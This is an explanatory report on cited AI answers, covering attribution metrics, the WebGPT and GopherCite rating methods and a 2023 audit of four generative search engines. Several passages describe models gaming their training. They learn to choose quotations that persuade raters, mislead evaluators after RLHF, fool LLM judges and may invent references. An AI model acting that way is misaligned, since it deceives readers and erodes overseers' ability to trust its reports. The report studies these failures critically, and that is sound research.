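# Trust in AI answers with citations when nobody checks the sources

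## What a citation in an AI answer claims, and what checking it involves

Many AI systems now give cited answers, which are answers with links or numbered references to web pages. Some come from generative search engines, such as Perplexity or the AI Overviews in Google Search, which retrieve web pages and write one answer from them. Others come from research agents, often sold as "deep research", which search in many steps before writing a long report. In both cases, a citation works like a footnote, pointing the reader to the evidence.

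A citation after a sentence implies that the statement appears on the cited page, but often it does not. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four such engines and found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences in the engines' answers. Checking whether a citation supports a sentence takes several different judgements, and studies of cited answers vary in which ones they measure.

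### How a generative search engine writes a cited answer

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization*, divide the process of producing an answer into retrieval, content extraction and response generation. During retrieval, the system looks for relevant pages. Google says its model turns one question into several related searches. A question about a weedy lawn, for example, also triggers searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Software then reduces each page to plain text. Useful passages can get lost at this stage among menus and other clutter, or because the system cuts off the end of a page that is too long. Finally, a language model receives the question and the extracted passages and writes the answer.

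AI systems can add citations at different points in producing an answer. In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) distinguish three approaches. In generative citation, the model writes the reference markers as it writes the sentences. Attribution-first systems select evidence and then write from it. Post-hoc systems finish the answer and then look for sources to attach.

When a model writes its own citation markers, it predicts them as it predicts any other text. The surrounding software can make sure that each marker points to a real source. Anthropic's *Citations*, a page of developer documentation, guarantees valid pointers to the documents a developer has supplied. OpenAI returns the address and title of each cited page, along with the start and end positions of the relevant passage in the answer. Even when a pointer is valid, the source may not support the sentence that cites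 it.

### Why the page may not match the sentence

A language model can often answer from what it learned in training, without using the retrieved pages. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. It has two documents, one stating that Berlin is the capital and one praising Berlin's night-life. If it answers from memory and then looks for a document that mentions Berlin, it may cite the first, and nobody will notice a problem because that document supports the answer. It may equally cite the second, which does not. Wallat and colleagues call this practice of answering first and finding a citation afterwards post-rationalisation, and in their experiment it accounted for up to 57% of citations.

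Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models attach citations to claims made from memory. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gave the original fact must have taken it from memory. Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. In the four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of those claims carried a citation, close to the rate for claims that did come from the passages. The percentages of claims from memory are a poor guide to commercial products, because all six models are small and, in the two where the researchers varied the size of the change, the percentage rose as the false date moved further from the true one. The citation rates are more informative, because they show that the presence of a citation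 gave almost no indication of whether the model had used the passage. Training models to give correct answers does not seem to fix this. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia, and that search agents rewarded for correct answers during training did no better than the model they started from.

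These experiments test where a statement came from, which is separate from whether a source backs it. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) supplies the usual terms. Contributive attribution traces an output to whatever produced it, while corroborative attribution looks for a source that agrees with it. Abbas and colleagues argue that a page cannot confirm a claim if it merely agrees with the claim and did not produce it. That seems too strong from the reader's side, since someone who opens the page and finds the fact there has evidence for it, however the model arrived at the sentence. Their concern is stronger where sources conflict, because a system looking for agreement will pass over the pages that disagree. Below, "support" is meant in the corroborative sense.

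Citations can also be incomplete when an answer combines several sources. Liu told Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that the systems do well when they can copy from a page but struggle when they must combine several. Buchmann and Gurevych give the example of a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model can give the right date but cite only one of the two documents, so the reader can't confirm the answer from the citation. On one set of such multi-step questions, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited about 87% of the necessary documents even when it answered correctly, compared with 100% on a set where one document was enough.

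Research agents have more points where errors can enter, because several models pass notes to one another before the final report. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare this to a game of telephone and sort the errors into four types: content that nothing in the model's input supports, reliance on notes that had no citation, sentences that lose their citation, and citations that cover only part of what the sentence draws on. In AI-Q, an open-source agent from Nvidia, the snippets that one component copied from single documents were faulty in 3.8% of sampled cases. The research notes that another component wrote from such material were faulty in 70.8%.

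### Five separate checks

Suppose a generative search engine gives the height of the lighthouse at Port Velmar, an invented town, as 41 metres. The tower is only 23 metres tall, but it stands on a cliff that puts its lamp 41 metres above the sea. Each row of the table shows a citation that fails that row's check but passes the checks in the rows above.

| What the checker asks | A citation that fails at this point |
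|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The link leads to an address on the town's website where there was never a page. |
| Is it on the topic? | The link opens the Port Velmar ferry timetable. |
| Does it support the statement? | The harbour authority's page about the lighthouse puts the lamp 41 metres above the sea and gives no height for the tower. |
| Is it reliable? | A souvenir shop's blog gives the tower's height as 41 metres and does not explain where the figure comes from. |
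| Is the statement true? | A respected encyclopedia gives the tower's height as 41 metres, because an editor mixed up the two figures. |

The statement is false, even though the encyclopedia supports it. If an engine had instead given the correct height of 23 metres and cited the ferry timetable, its statement would have been true but unsupported.

*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes a report that correctly gave the price of Synopsys's purchase of Ansys as $35 billion but cited a page that, judging by a web archive, had never existed. Another report said a British competition inquiry into Amazon ended in February 2024. It cited the government's own page on the case, but the timetable on that page gives the end date as 3 November.

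Even checking that a source exists takes some care, because a dead link may once have worked. In *Verified Misguidance* (2026), the share of unreachable citations ranged from 2.1% to 15.5% across ten models. One of these citations pointed to a national climate assessment on a government site that had since closed. The reader can't check the claim whether the address was invented or the page has vanished, but these are different faults for someone repairing the system, and both differ from a live page that lacks the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) also treats a missing source and a missing fact as separate failures.

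A reader who glances at a cited page will notice if it is on the wrong topic, but little else. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) checked reports from 14 models for working links, relevant pages and supported facts. Among the leading commercial models, links worked more than 94% of the time and pages were on topic more than 80% of the time, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Onweller and colleagues call the last measure "factual accuracy", but they compared each claim only with its cited page, so it measures whether the page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

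AI answers that reach the same conclusion can cite sources that differ in reliability. *Verified Misguidance* reports that ten models all reached the same conclusion when asked a medical question about fish oil and vitamin A. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health, while those from Perplexity and Google cited marketing blogs, a difference nobody could have seen from the wording of the answers.

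### The attribution test

Most of this research relies on a definition of support from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if an ordinary listener would affirm a sentence of the form "According to this source, the statement holds". Their example is the claim that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage that gives his birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968 supports the claim, even though it never states his age.

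The test applies to what a sentence means in its context. "He was 25 years old" can't be checked until someone works out who "he" is and which moment the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore had their raters decide whether an output made sense before showing them the source, because people who can see the source tend to fill in the gaps. The raters then failed any statement with misleading wording, missing context or even a slightly altered detail.

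Some citations are hard to judge because reasonable people can disagree about how much background knowledge to allow. For example, a page that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports a total of 558 minutes only if the reader knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all three times refer to the cinema versions. Many newer studies replace the human checker with a language model, called an LLM judge, which introduces errors of its own. Hirsch and colleagues compared their automatic method with human labels on 50 sentences and found 76% agreement.

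Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left truth and source quality to other measures. Liu and colleagues also separate these from citation quality. In their account, a system with good citations lets people see where a statement comes from and decide for themselves whether to believe it.

### Recall, precision and F1

Liu and colleagues turned the test into scores for a whole answer. Citation recall is the share of statements needing a source that their citations fully support:

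Citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ statements that need a source

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they follow:

Citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

Here N is the number of citations in the answer, and F is the number that fully support their statement. P is the number that support only part of their statement, counted only when the citations on that statement fully support it together and none does so alone. A system can therefore build a sentence from two pages without penalty, but it gets no credit for adding a partly relevant page to one that already supports the whole sentence.

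The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Take an answer about the Port Velmar lighthouse with four statements and five citations, to pages A to E.

| Statement and its citations | What the pages contain | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1872 and burned paraffin until 1925. (A, B) | A has the opening date, B the fuel and the year it ended. | Yes, together | A and B |
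| The tower is 23 metres tall and made of granite. (C, D) | C has both facts, D only the granite. | Yes, from C alone | C |
| The last keeper left in 1988, when the lamp became automatic. (E) | E has the keeper's departure and nothing about the lamp. | No | None |
| Visitors can climb the tower in summer. (no citation) | | No | None |

Citations fully support two of the four statements, so recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50. In the precision formula, F is 1 (page C), P is 2 (pages A and B) and N is 5, so precision is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. F1 is then 2 × 0.60 × 0.50 ÷ 1.10, or about 0.55. If the answer ended by asking whether the reader wanted directions, that sentence would not count, because a question makes no claim to verify.

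A system can get a high score on either recall or precision without citing well. If it cited every page on the web after every sentence, it would have high recall but very low precision. If it attached a single good citation to a long answer, it would have perfect precision but very low recall. The harmonic mean of the two scores stays close to the lower one.

The counting rules also affect how alarming a low score is. Liu and colleagues require a source for every statement about the outside world, including "The sky is blue", and they count by sentence, so one unsupported detail makes the whole sentence count as unsupported. A recall of 50% therefore means that a reader could fully confirm half of an answer's sentences from its own citations, not that the other half is doubtful.

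### Raters, readers and reward models

Such scores come from raters, who judge answers for an evaluation or for training data, while readers use answers for their own purposes. The raters in Liu and colleagues' study had written guidelines, took a qualification test, and earned a dollar for each cited answer, which took them about four minutes. They first saw each answer without its citations and rated its perceived utility (how helpful and informative it seemed). They later went through the cited pages and copied out the sentences that supported each statement, so the utility ratings record an impression formed before any checking. Readers have no guidelines or pay, and they often turn to a cited answer to avoid reading the pages. A study that requires raters to check citations therefore measures how good the citations are but provides very little evidence of what readers do with them.

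Some raters only compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one, which is called a preference vote. Developers use large numbers of these votes to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. In the standard method, the model predicts that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), and training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the votes. A lead of one point corresponds to about a 73% chance of winning. Developers then train another model to write answers that score highly. The reward model learns whatever features go along with winning, without access to the raters' reasons. Citations that support an answer can raise its score if raters open the sources and mark down answers whose citations fail. But if raters vote for answers that merely look well sourced, that appearance raises the score, and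 the next model learns to produce more of it whether or not the cited pages support its claims.

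## WebGPT and GopherCite: early assistants trained on ratings of quoted evidence

The early research systems WebGPT (OpenAI, 2021) and GopherCite (DeepMind, 2022) were trained on raters' judgments of cited answers. Both showed short quotations from web pages beside each answer, so a rater could judge the support for a claim without opening the page. Newer models have long surpassed both systems, but the two remain useful cases because their developers published the rating procedures and explained how a model trained this way might learn to persuade raters instead of informing them.

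### How WebGPT searched, quoted and answered

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, the part of the page in view and a summary of its past actions. It replied with one command, such as searching Bing, following a link or scrolling down. A quote command saved a passage from the current page with the page's title and domain name. Browsing ended when the model issued a stop command or reached a limit on its actions or on the total length of its quotations. The model then used the question and the saved passages to write an answer with numbered references to those passages.

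Contractors supplied two kinds of training data, with nearly all the questions taken from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. In about 6,000 demonstrations, they used the same browser to answer questions, and the model learned to imitate them. In about 21,500 comparisons, they chose the better of two answers, and these choices were used to train a reward model. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest reward-model score.

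Raters spent about ten minutes on each comparison. They read both answers with their quoted passages, rated how trustworthy the sources were, and marked how well each claim was supported. A claim passed if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. Raters then said which answer was more useful overall, and the researchers asked them to give most weight to whether an answer contained unsupported information. Nakano and colleagues did not require raters to do independent research, and no step of their published procedure involved reading the full pages that the passages came from.

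The judgements about support had less influence on training than this procedure suggests. For most of the project, raters could skip everything except the final choice in 90% of comparisons, and the reward model learned only from that choice. Nakano and colleagues also tried training it to predict some of the other judgements, but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. WebGPT's reward was therefore based on raters' overall preferences rather than a measurement of support, although raters were told to consider support.

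### WebGPT's two preference tests

In one test, raters compared WebGPT's answers with answers that contractors had written using the same browser. Both sets had references. Raters preferred WebGPT's answers 56% of the time, with a tie counted as half a win for each side.

The other test compared WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers from Reddit, and raters preferred WebGPT's 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues first removed all citations and references from WebGPT's answers, because Reddit answers seldom have them and raters could otherwise have told which answer came from the model. The researchers also worried that their detailed criteria might not match what ordinary users want, so they hired new raters and gave them much shorter instructions. These raters were supposed to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine, but not to click on links in the answers.

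Neither result shows how citations affect a rater's opinion, because both sets of answers had citations in the first test and WebGPT's were removed for the second. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% figure more meaningful, partly because it is hard to check facts without references, even with a search engine. They also noted that WebGPT's style still differed from Reddit's in the second test, and that many Reddit questions attract only a few low-effort answers.

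### How GopherCite worked and what its raters saw

GopherCite had a simpler search process. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) passed each question straight to Google Search and gave the resulting pages to Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. For each attempt at an answer, the model received as much of one page as would fit. It wrote a short claim, then the page's title, then a quotation. The software limited the quotation to word-for-word text from the page, so the model could not invent one. After up to 64 attempts spread across the pages, a reward model picked the answer to show.

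Because the model wrote its claim before the quotation, it could pick a quotation to fit a claim it had already made, which Wallat and colleagues later called post-rationalisation. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that the claim was based on the quotation.

Raters saw each claim in a blue box and its quotation in a grey one, under the page's title. The researchers left out the page's address and told raters not to use Google or any other outside tool. For each answer, raters made two judgements:

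- **Plausible:** the answer would be a reasonable, on-topic reply in a conversation.
- **Supported:** the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the entire answer was true. An answer failed if the rater knew it to be false or needed more information.

They then chose the better of two answers, and were to prefer one that passed both tests over one that did not.

This definition of support differs from the attribution test of Rashkin and colleagues because GopherCite's raters had to decide whether the quotation convinced them. It is stricter in that an answer the rater knows to be false should fail even if a page states it. But it is also weaker, because a convincing excerpt passes even if the rest of the page withdraws the claim. Raters judged the quotation without the page, and the reward model, trained on about 33,000 rated pairs, also received only the quotation.

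### GopherCite's results

Menick and colleagues tested GopherCite on 115 factual questions that people had typed into Google. They also showed raters several alternatives, some of which paired a human annotator's answer with weaker evidence.

| Answer and evidence | Rated supported and plausible |
|---|---|
| Human annotator's answer and chosen paragraph | 83.5% |
| GopherCite, best version | 80.0% |
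| FiD-DPR, an earlier question-answering system, with a passage it retrieved | 58.3% |
| Human annotator's answer with the most closely matching sentence in the article | 51.3% |
| Human annotator's answer with a random sentence from the article | 3.5% |

The margins of error are about six points for the top two rows, so the gap between GopherCite and the human annotators may be due to chance. The last row shows that raters almost never accepted a good answer when the quotation beside it was irrelevant, so the presence of a quotation was not enough to persuade them. However, these raters had been screened, had the passage in front of them, and were explicitly told to judge it.

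On 121 questions from the Reddit forum, 66.9% of GopherCite's answers were both supported and plausible. In the best alternative, Gopher answered without this training, and software then attached a similar passage from the search results. That method reached 42.1%. GopherCite could also reply "I don't know" when the reward model gave its answer a low score. When it declined about 30% of the questions, more than 90% of its remaining answers to factual questions and more than 80% of those to Reddit questions met both criteria.

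Menick and colleagues also compared GopherCite's answers with Reddit's top-voted answers, but unlike the WebGPT team, they kept the citations and used only Reddit answers that linked to a source. They merged each GopherCite claim and its quotation into a single text so that the two sides would look alike. Raters could consider how reliable a source seemed from its title or address, but were told not to visit it. Raters preferred GopherCite's answers 42.9% of the time. This figure isn't comparable to WebGPT's 69%, because the questions, raters, instructions and treatment of citations all differed.

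### Why use quotations, and how they can mislead

Ratings can make a model more accurate only if raters can tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones. Many claims are too technical or too vague for that, and Nakano and colleagues found that their raters struggled to spot subtle errors. With quoted evidence, raters can judge whether a passage supports a claim, which is easier than researching the claim from scratch. It is also easier to write clear rules for this task, which should make raters agree more often and give the reward model cleaner data. Menick and colleagues add that an exact quotation takes less work to check than a link to a whole page.

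WebGPT's raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. Nakano and colleagues give no figure for the same task without references, so their results do not show how much the quotations helped.

Both teams also objected that their own method rewards a model for choosing passages that raters find convincing, even when those passages misrepresent the wider evidence. Menick and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a study without mentioning that several others failed to replicate it. Suppose some of a system's 64 drafts quote only the original study, while others describe the whole disputed record. A rater who sees only the quotations may well find the first kind clearer and better supported. If enough raters prefer those drafts, the system will return similar ones more often, even though every quotation is genuine and the model has no intention to deceive. OpenAI concluded in its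 announcement of WebGPT that citing sources would eventually not be enough for judging factual accuracy.

There is little direct evidence that WebGPT did this. Nakano and colleagues saw early signs in the way it accepted the assumptions built into questions. They wrote 60 questions about conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, each in a sceptical, neutral or believing form. Believing questions, such as "Why did the government fake the moon landing?", tended to get inaccurate answers more often, but the researchers thought the sample too small for firm conclusions. The form of the question had no clear effect on whether the answer endorsed the false belief. The test also measured the accuracy of the answers, not whether the model had passed over better evidence.

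*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) gives stronger support to the general worry. Training on human feedback raised evaluators' approval of answers by 6.0 to 9.4 percentage points but barely improved correctness. After the training, evaluators also made more mistakes and more often accepted wrong answers with full confidence. The experiment studied persuasive answers in general and did not isolate the effect of the model's choice of quotations.

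Both teams suggested debate as a remedy, with one model looking for evidence for a claim and another looking for evidence against it, so that the rater sees what a selective quotation leaves out. Neither team tested this. Nakano and colleagues also warned that citations make answers look more authoritative, which could lead to overreliance by readers (accepting an AI answer that is wrong).

### Supported, plausible and false

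A quotation can also be faithful to its page and still support a false answer. Menick and colleagues showed this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions written to draw out common misconceptions. When raters followed the usual procedure and saw each claim beside its quotation, they judged 59.3% of GopherCite's answers supported and plausible. When raters saw the same claims without quotations, next to lists of correct and incorrect answers, they judged only 22.4% truthful. Even if every truthful answer was also rated supported and plausible, more than three in five of the supported and plausible answers were not rated truthful.

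GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, and quoted a page about the company's slogan. It answered "burn them" when asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters marked both answers as supported, although their instructions were to fail any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest they noticed the problem. Menick and colleagues say the data they used to train the system and check the ratings did not cover such cases.

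They also point to a difficulty that better instructions would not remove. GopherCite needed a passage to quote, and few pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings. When a page did correct a misconception, the system could do well. For example, it correctly said that people use all of their brain, and quoted an article debunking the idea that they use only 10%. In their summary for general readers, *GopherCite* (2022), Menick, Trebacz and colleagues suggest letting a system ask whether the user wants the literal truth or the truth within an advertisement.

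WebGPT did better on TruthfulQA, with 75% of its answers true and 54% both true and informative. Nakano and colleagues credit Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. But WebGPT still sometimes quoted very unreliable sources, and it told one questioner that the power of thought could make a wish come true. TruthfulQA's questions are designed to elicit false answers, so neither system's results show how often it would be wrong on ordinary questions.

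### How later systems learn to cite

Much of the published work from 2025 and 2026 replaces raters with automated checks. One exception, *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026), collected people's views on which sentences need a citation and trained models to match them, with a reported improvement of 11.8%. This teaches a model where to put citations, but not how to tell whether the cited page supports the sentence.

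Some automated rewards rely on a known correct answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) rewards a citation only when the statement before it matches the known answer. It also rewards the model for declining questions that cannot be answered. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a small model to find the paper that a scientific passage cites. It rewards the model for choosing the same paper as the passage's author, so the training depends on the author having cited well.

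A long report has no single correct answer, so developers of research agents often use an LLM judge to score reports. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained an open research agent on scores from a judge that applied criteria written for each question. A separate reward covered citation quality. The researchers found that a model could raise its citation precision by copying retrieved text word for word, so they added criteria that penalised such tricks. When they continued one training run both with and without the citation reward, overall performance was similar.

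Other teams build the check on support into the main score. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a constructed question into small facts. It rewards an agent for supporting each fact with a cited page and for connecting the facts to the final answer. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), the citation reward is:

Citation reward = 0.6 × average F1 + 0.4 × format score

The F1 part depends on a judge deciding whether a passage supports each statement. The judge's instructions count a statement as fully supported when "most information" in it comes from the passage, which is looser than the attribution test. A model trained on this standard could get full marks for sentences that a careful reader would reject.

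LLM judges sometimes accept bad citations and reject good ones, and each kind of mistake would affect a model trained on their ratings differently. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on 624 claims paired with citations, after deliberately introducing errors into about 60% of the claims. The judges rejected at least about 86% of the altered claims, whatever the type of error, but also rejected between 18% and 47% of the citations that did support their claims. Leung and colleagues expect a judge that is too strict to produce models that hedge too much or cite too little, and a lenient one to reward bad citations. They did not train a model to test this, and all the claims came from a single report.

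A model can also learn to exploit an automated judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which models fooled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers. Automated checks can test far more citations than human raters could, but training can still reward a model for fooling the checker.

It is still unclear how much training rewards contribute to bad citations. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Asking for citations sharply increased the number of invented references in the post-trained versions, but not in the base versions. This could be because training rewards answers for looking well sourced, or, more simply, because post-trained models are better at following instructions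 and supply references when asked. Naboulsi answers the title's question "possibly, but not proven", because a proper test would have to change the reward during training and check whether the number of invented references changed with it.

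## The 2023 audit of four generative search engines

By early 2023 the public could get cited answers from several commercial search engines, and Microsoft reported 45 million chats in the first month of Bing Chat's public preview. Liu and colleagues collected answers for their audit from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat between late February and late March 2023. Newer audits have replaced its scores as a guide to current products, but two of its findings still matter. There is good evidence for the first, that raters found the answers useful even though citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The second is that the engines whose answers seemed most useful tended to have the least accurate citations, though this is based on only four data points, one for each engine.

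### The questions, the raters and the three steps

Each engine received the same 1,450 questions. Seven hundred were real Google queries, grouped by the kind of answer Wikipedia offers, such as a short phrase, a paragraph, a table or nothing. The rest came in five sets of 150: essay questions from the entrance exam of All Souls College, Oxford; debate questions written by a language model; keyword searches based on WikiHow titles; and two sets from the Reddit forum that supplied most of WebGPT's questions. One Reddit set dated from before July 2018. For the other, the researchers watched the forum and queried the engines within five minutes of each new post, so that no engine could find the thread and copy its replies. This precaution made little difference to average recall, which was 48.5% on the old questions and 46.0% on the new ones.

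The researchers left out ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which did not yet attach citations to their statements. NeevaAI, which showed its answers inside an ordinary page of search results, gave no answer to 22.7% of the questions. The other three engines answered almost every question, so there were about 5,450 answers to rate across all four.

The 34 raters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. To qualify, they read the guidelines and evaluated five sample answers, for which they earned $6.50 and received individual feedback. They then worked through each answer in three steps:

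1. With the citations hidden, they read the question and the answer. On a five-point scale, they rated how far they agreed that the answer was fluent and that it was "a helpful and informative answer to the query".
2. They unticked any sentence that needed no source.
3. They read the pages cited for each remaining sentence and judged whether each page gave full, partial or no support. If a sentence had several citations, they also judged whether the pages supported it together. They pasted in the shortest passage that justified a judgement of full or partial support.

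A page that would not open counted as no support. Annotators earned $1 for each answer with citations, which took about four minutes to check, so they made about $15 an hour. They earned $0.38 for each answer without citations.

Most answers had one rater, but a random sample of 250 had three each. Pairs of raters agreed 82.0% of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2% of the time on whether several citations together supported a sentence. They agreed more often on fluency (88.5%) and usefulness (86.4%), but for those two figures the researchers first merged "agree" with "strongly agree" and "disagree" with "strongly disagree". Almost all the differences between the engines' usefulness scores could lie inside one of those merged categories, so the 86.4% figure is little help in judging how reliable those differences are.

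### The results, with and without YouChat

| Engine | Fluency (out of 5) | Perceived utility (out of 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.40 | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% | 70.9% |
| NeevaAI | 4.43 | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% | 69.8% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.51 | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% | 70.6% |
| YouChat | 4.59 | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% | 18.9% |
| Average | 4.48 | 4.50 | 51.5% | 74.5% | 57.6% |

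Liu and colleagues called the average recall and precision "unacceptably low" for tools that already had millions of users. The average recall of 51.5% is not typical of any of the four engines, because YouChat's recall was 11.1% and the other three averaged 65.0%. Excluding YouChat raises average precision less, from 74.5% to 78.1%.

YouChat often gave no citations at all. Readers can see when a sentence has no citation, but they have to open the cited page to find out that it doesn't support the sentence. Recall counts both kinds of sentence as unsupported, so precision is the more relevant score for readers who trust citations without checking them. Even for the best engine, about one in ten citations did not properly support the sentence they were attached to.

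The audit counted sentences, not whole responses, and many of the citations that fell short still gave partial support. A summary line in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) therefore overstates the findings when it says that 50% of "responses" lack supportive citations and that a quarter of the citations are off point. Liu and colleagues also released 11,037 judgements of single citations. The cited page fully supported the sentence in 73% of them, partly supported it in 17%, and gave no support in 10%.

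Recall and precision also varied widely with the kind of question. When a Wikipedia paragraph contained a short answer, average recall was 65.9% and precision 81.5%. They fell to 44.3% and 67.8% on All Souls essay questions such as "What are the functions of fashion?", which few web pages answer. Liu and colleagues suspect that recall depends on whether the search turns up relevant pages, since an engine that finds no direct answer tends to write unsupported sentences.

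The researchers name two limits that affect how to read the scores. First, they judged whole sentences because there is no agreed definition of a single claim. Second, it is often unclear how much text a citation is meant to cover. A citation after two sentences might apply to both or only to the second, but the researchers credited it only to the sentence containing it. An engine that cited once at the end of a paragraph would therefore get a low recall even if the cited page supported every sentence.

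The audit is also limited because it measured whether citations supported the engines' statements, not whether those statements were true. It shows how often a reader who checked a citation would have failed to find support for the statement, but not how often the engines misled anyone.

### What the usefulness ratings can show

Nobody asked the raters to score usefulness again after they checked the citations. The audit therefore found high ratings alongside poor support, but it did not measure how checking would have affected the ratings. Some raters might have sharply lowered their score after finding a bad citation, while others might have kept it because they thought the answer was probably right anyway.

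One of the researchers' examples shows why a reader can miss an unsupported claim at first. Asked about the latest discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope, an engine wrote that Webb had captured the first direct image of an exoplanet, a planet orbiting another star. The cited NASA page says that researchers had used Webb to confirm an exoplanet for the first time, which is a different achievement. The engine's sentence is fluent, on topic and plausible, and somebody who asks such a question probably doesn't know enough to doubt it. Liu and colleagues call this combination of polish and weak support a "facade of trustworthiness".

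The citations cannot have contributed to the high ratings, because the raters could not see them in the first step. The ratings are therefore a fair measure of how the text alone came across, but they do not show whether citations make people trust an answer more. To test that, researchers would have to show people the same answer with and without citations.

### Testing the correlation

Liu and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between citation precision and perceived utility. A correlation of −1 would mean that one falls in a straight line as the other rises. They conclude that answers that seem more helpful often have inaccurate citations.

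The figure is easy to recompute from the engines' averages. Mean precision is 74.45 and mean utility is 4.50. The table gives each engine's distance from those means.

| Engine | Precision minus mean | Utility minus mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | +15.05 | −0.16 | −2.408 |
| NeevaAI | −2.45 | −0.02 | +0.049 |
| perplexity.ai | −1.75 | +0.06 | −0.105 |
| YouChat | −10.85 | +0.12 | −1.302 |

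The products add up to −3.766. The squared distances add up to 353.29 for precision and 0.0440 for utility, so:

Correlation = −3.766 ÷ √(353.29 × 0.0440) ≈ −0.955

The correlation is calculated correctly, but from only four points, one for each engine. With four pairs of unrelated, normally distributed numbers, every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely, so one at least this strong in either direction occurs about 4.5% of the time. That would be borderline even if the researchers had looked at only one correlation. Liu and colleagues reported four in the first version of the paper, from April 2023, pairing recall and precision with fluency and usefulness, and kept only the strongest in the published version.

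The differences in usefulness are also small, with the four averages ranging from 4.34 to 4.62 on a five-point scale, all between "agree" and "strongly agree". Much of the correlation comes from Bing Chat, which had by far the highest precision and the lowest usefulness. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.78, and three unrelated points would give one at least that strong about 43% of the time.

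The correlation between recall and usefulness is even less stable. In the first version it was −0.53, a weaker negative correlation that depends entirely on YouChat, which had the lowest recall and the highest usefulness. Among the other three engines the correlation is +0.96, so the engines that supported more of their sentences also seemed more useful.

Useful answers and accurate citations also often went together across question types. The paper gives precision and usefulness, averaged over the four engines, for each of twelve groups of questions, and the correlation between the two averages is +0.74. Essay questions scored lowest on both, while factual questions with short answers tended to score well on both. Easy questions probably account for much of the correlation, since an engine that finds a page with the answer can give a useful, well-supported response.

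The −0.96 correlation therefore describes four products in early 2023, and readers can't use it to decide which answers to distrust. Liu went further in the interview with Stanford HAI and said that people should be most suspicious of the statements that look most convincing. The raters never judged how convincing individual statements looked, and the paper reports no correlation across individual answers. Another researcher could calculate that correlation, because the released data contain both kinds of judgement for every answer.

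### Copying a source or answering the question

Liu and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the pattern. An engine that copies its sources closely will usually have accurate citations, because the copied text matches the page, but that text may not answer the question. An engine that writes more freely can address the question directly, but it may include claims that its sources don't support.

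One of the All Souls questions was whether cooperation or competition is the driving force guiding the evolution of society. Bing Chat replied that some researchers believe cooperation drives evolution and that others name mutation and competition, then asked, "What do you think?" It had taken both statements almost word for word from pages about biological evolution. The citations fully supported both statements, but the answer had nothing to do with society.

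YouChat's reply to the same question said that cooperation helps people build efficient systems, competition encourages innovation, and both shape society. The reply was on topic but had no citations, so it shows an engine gaining usefulness while losing recall. It doesn't illustrate the −0.96 correlation between precision and usefulness, which was stronger and more stable than the one for recall, because precision can't be measured in an answer without citations.

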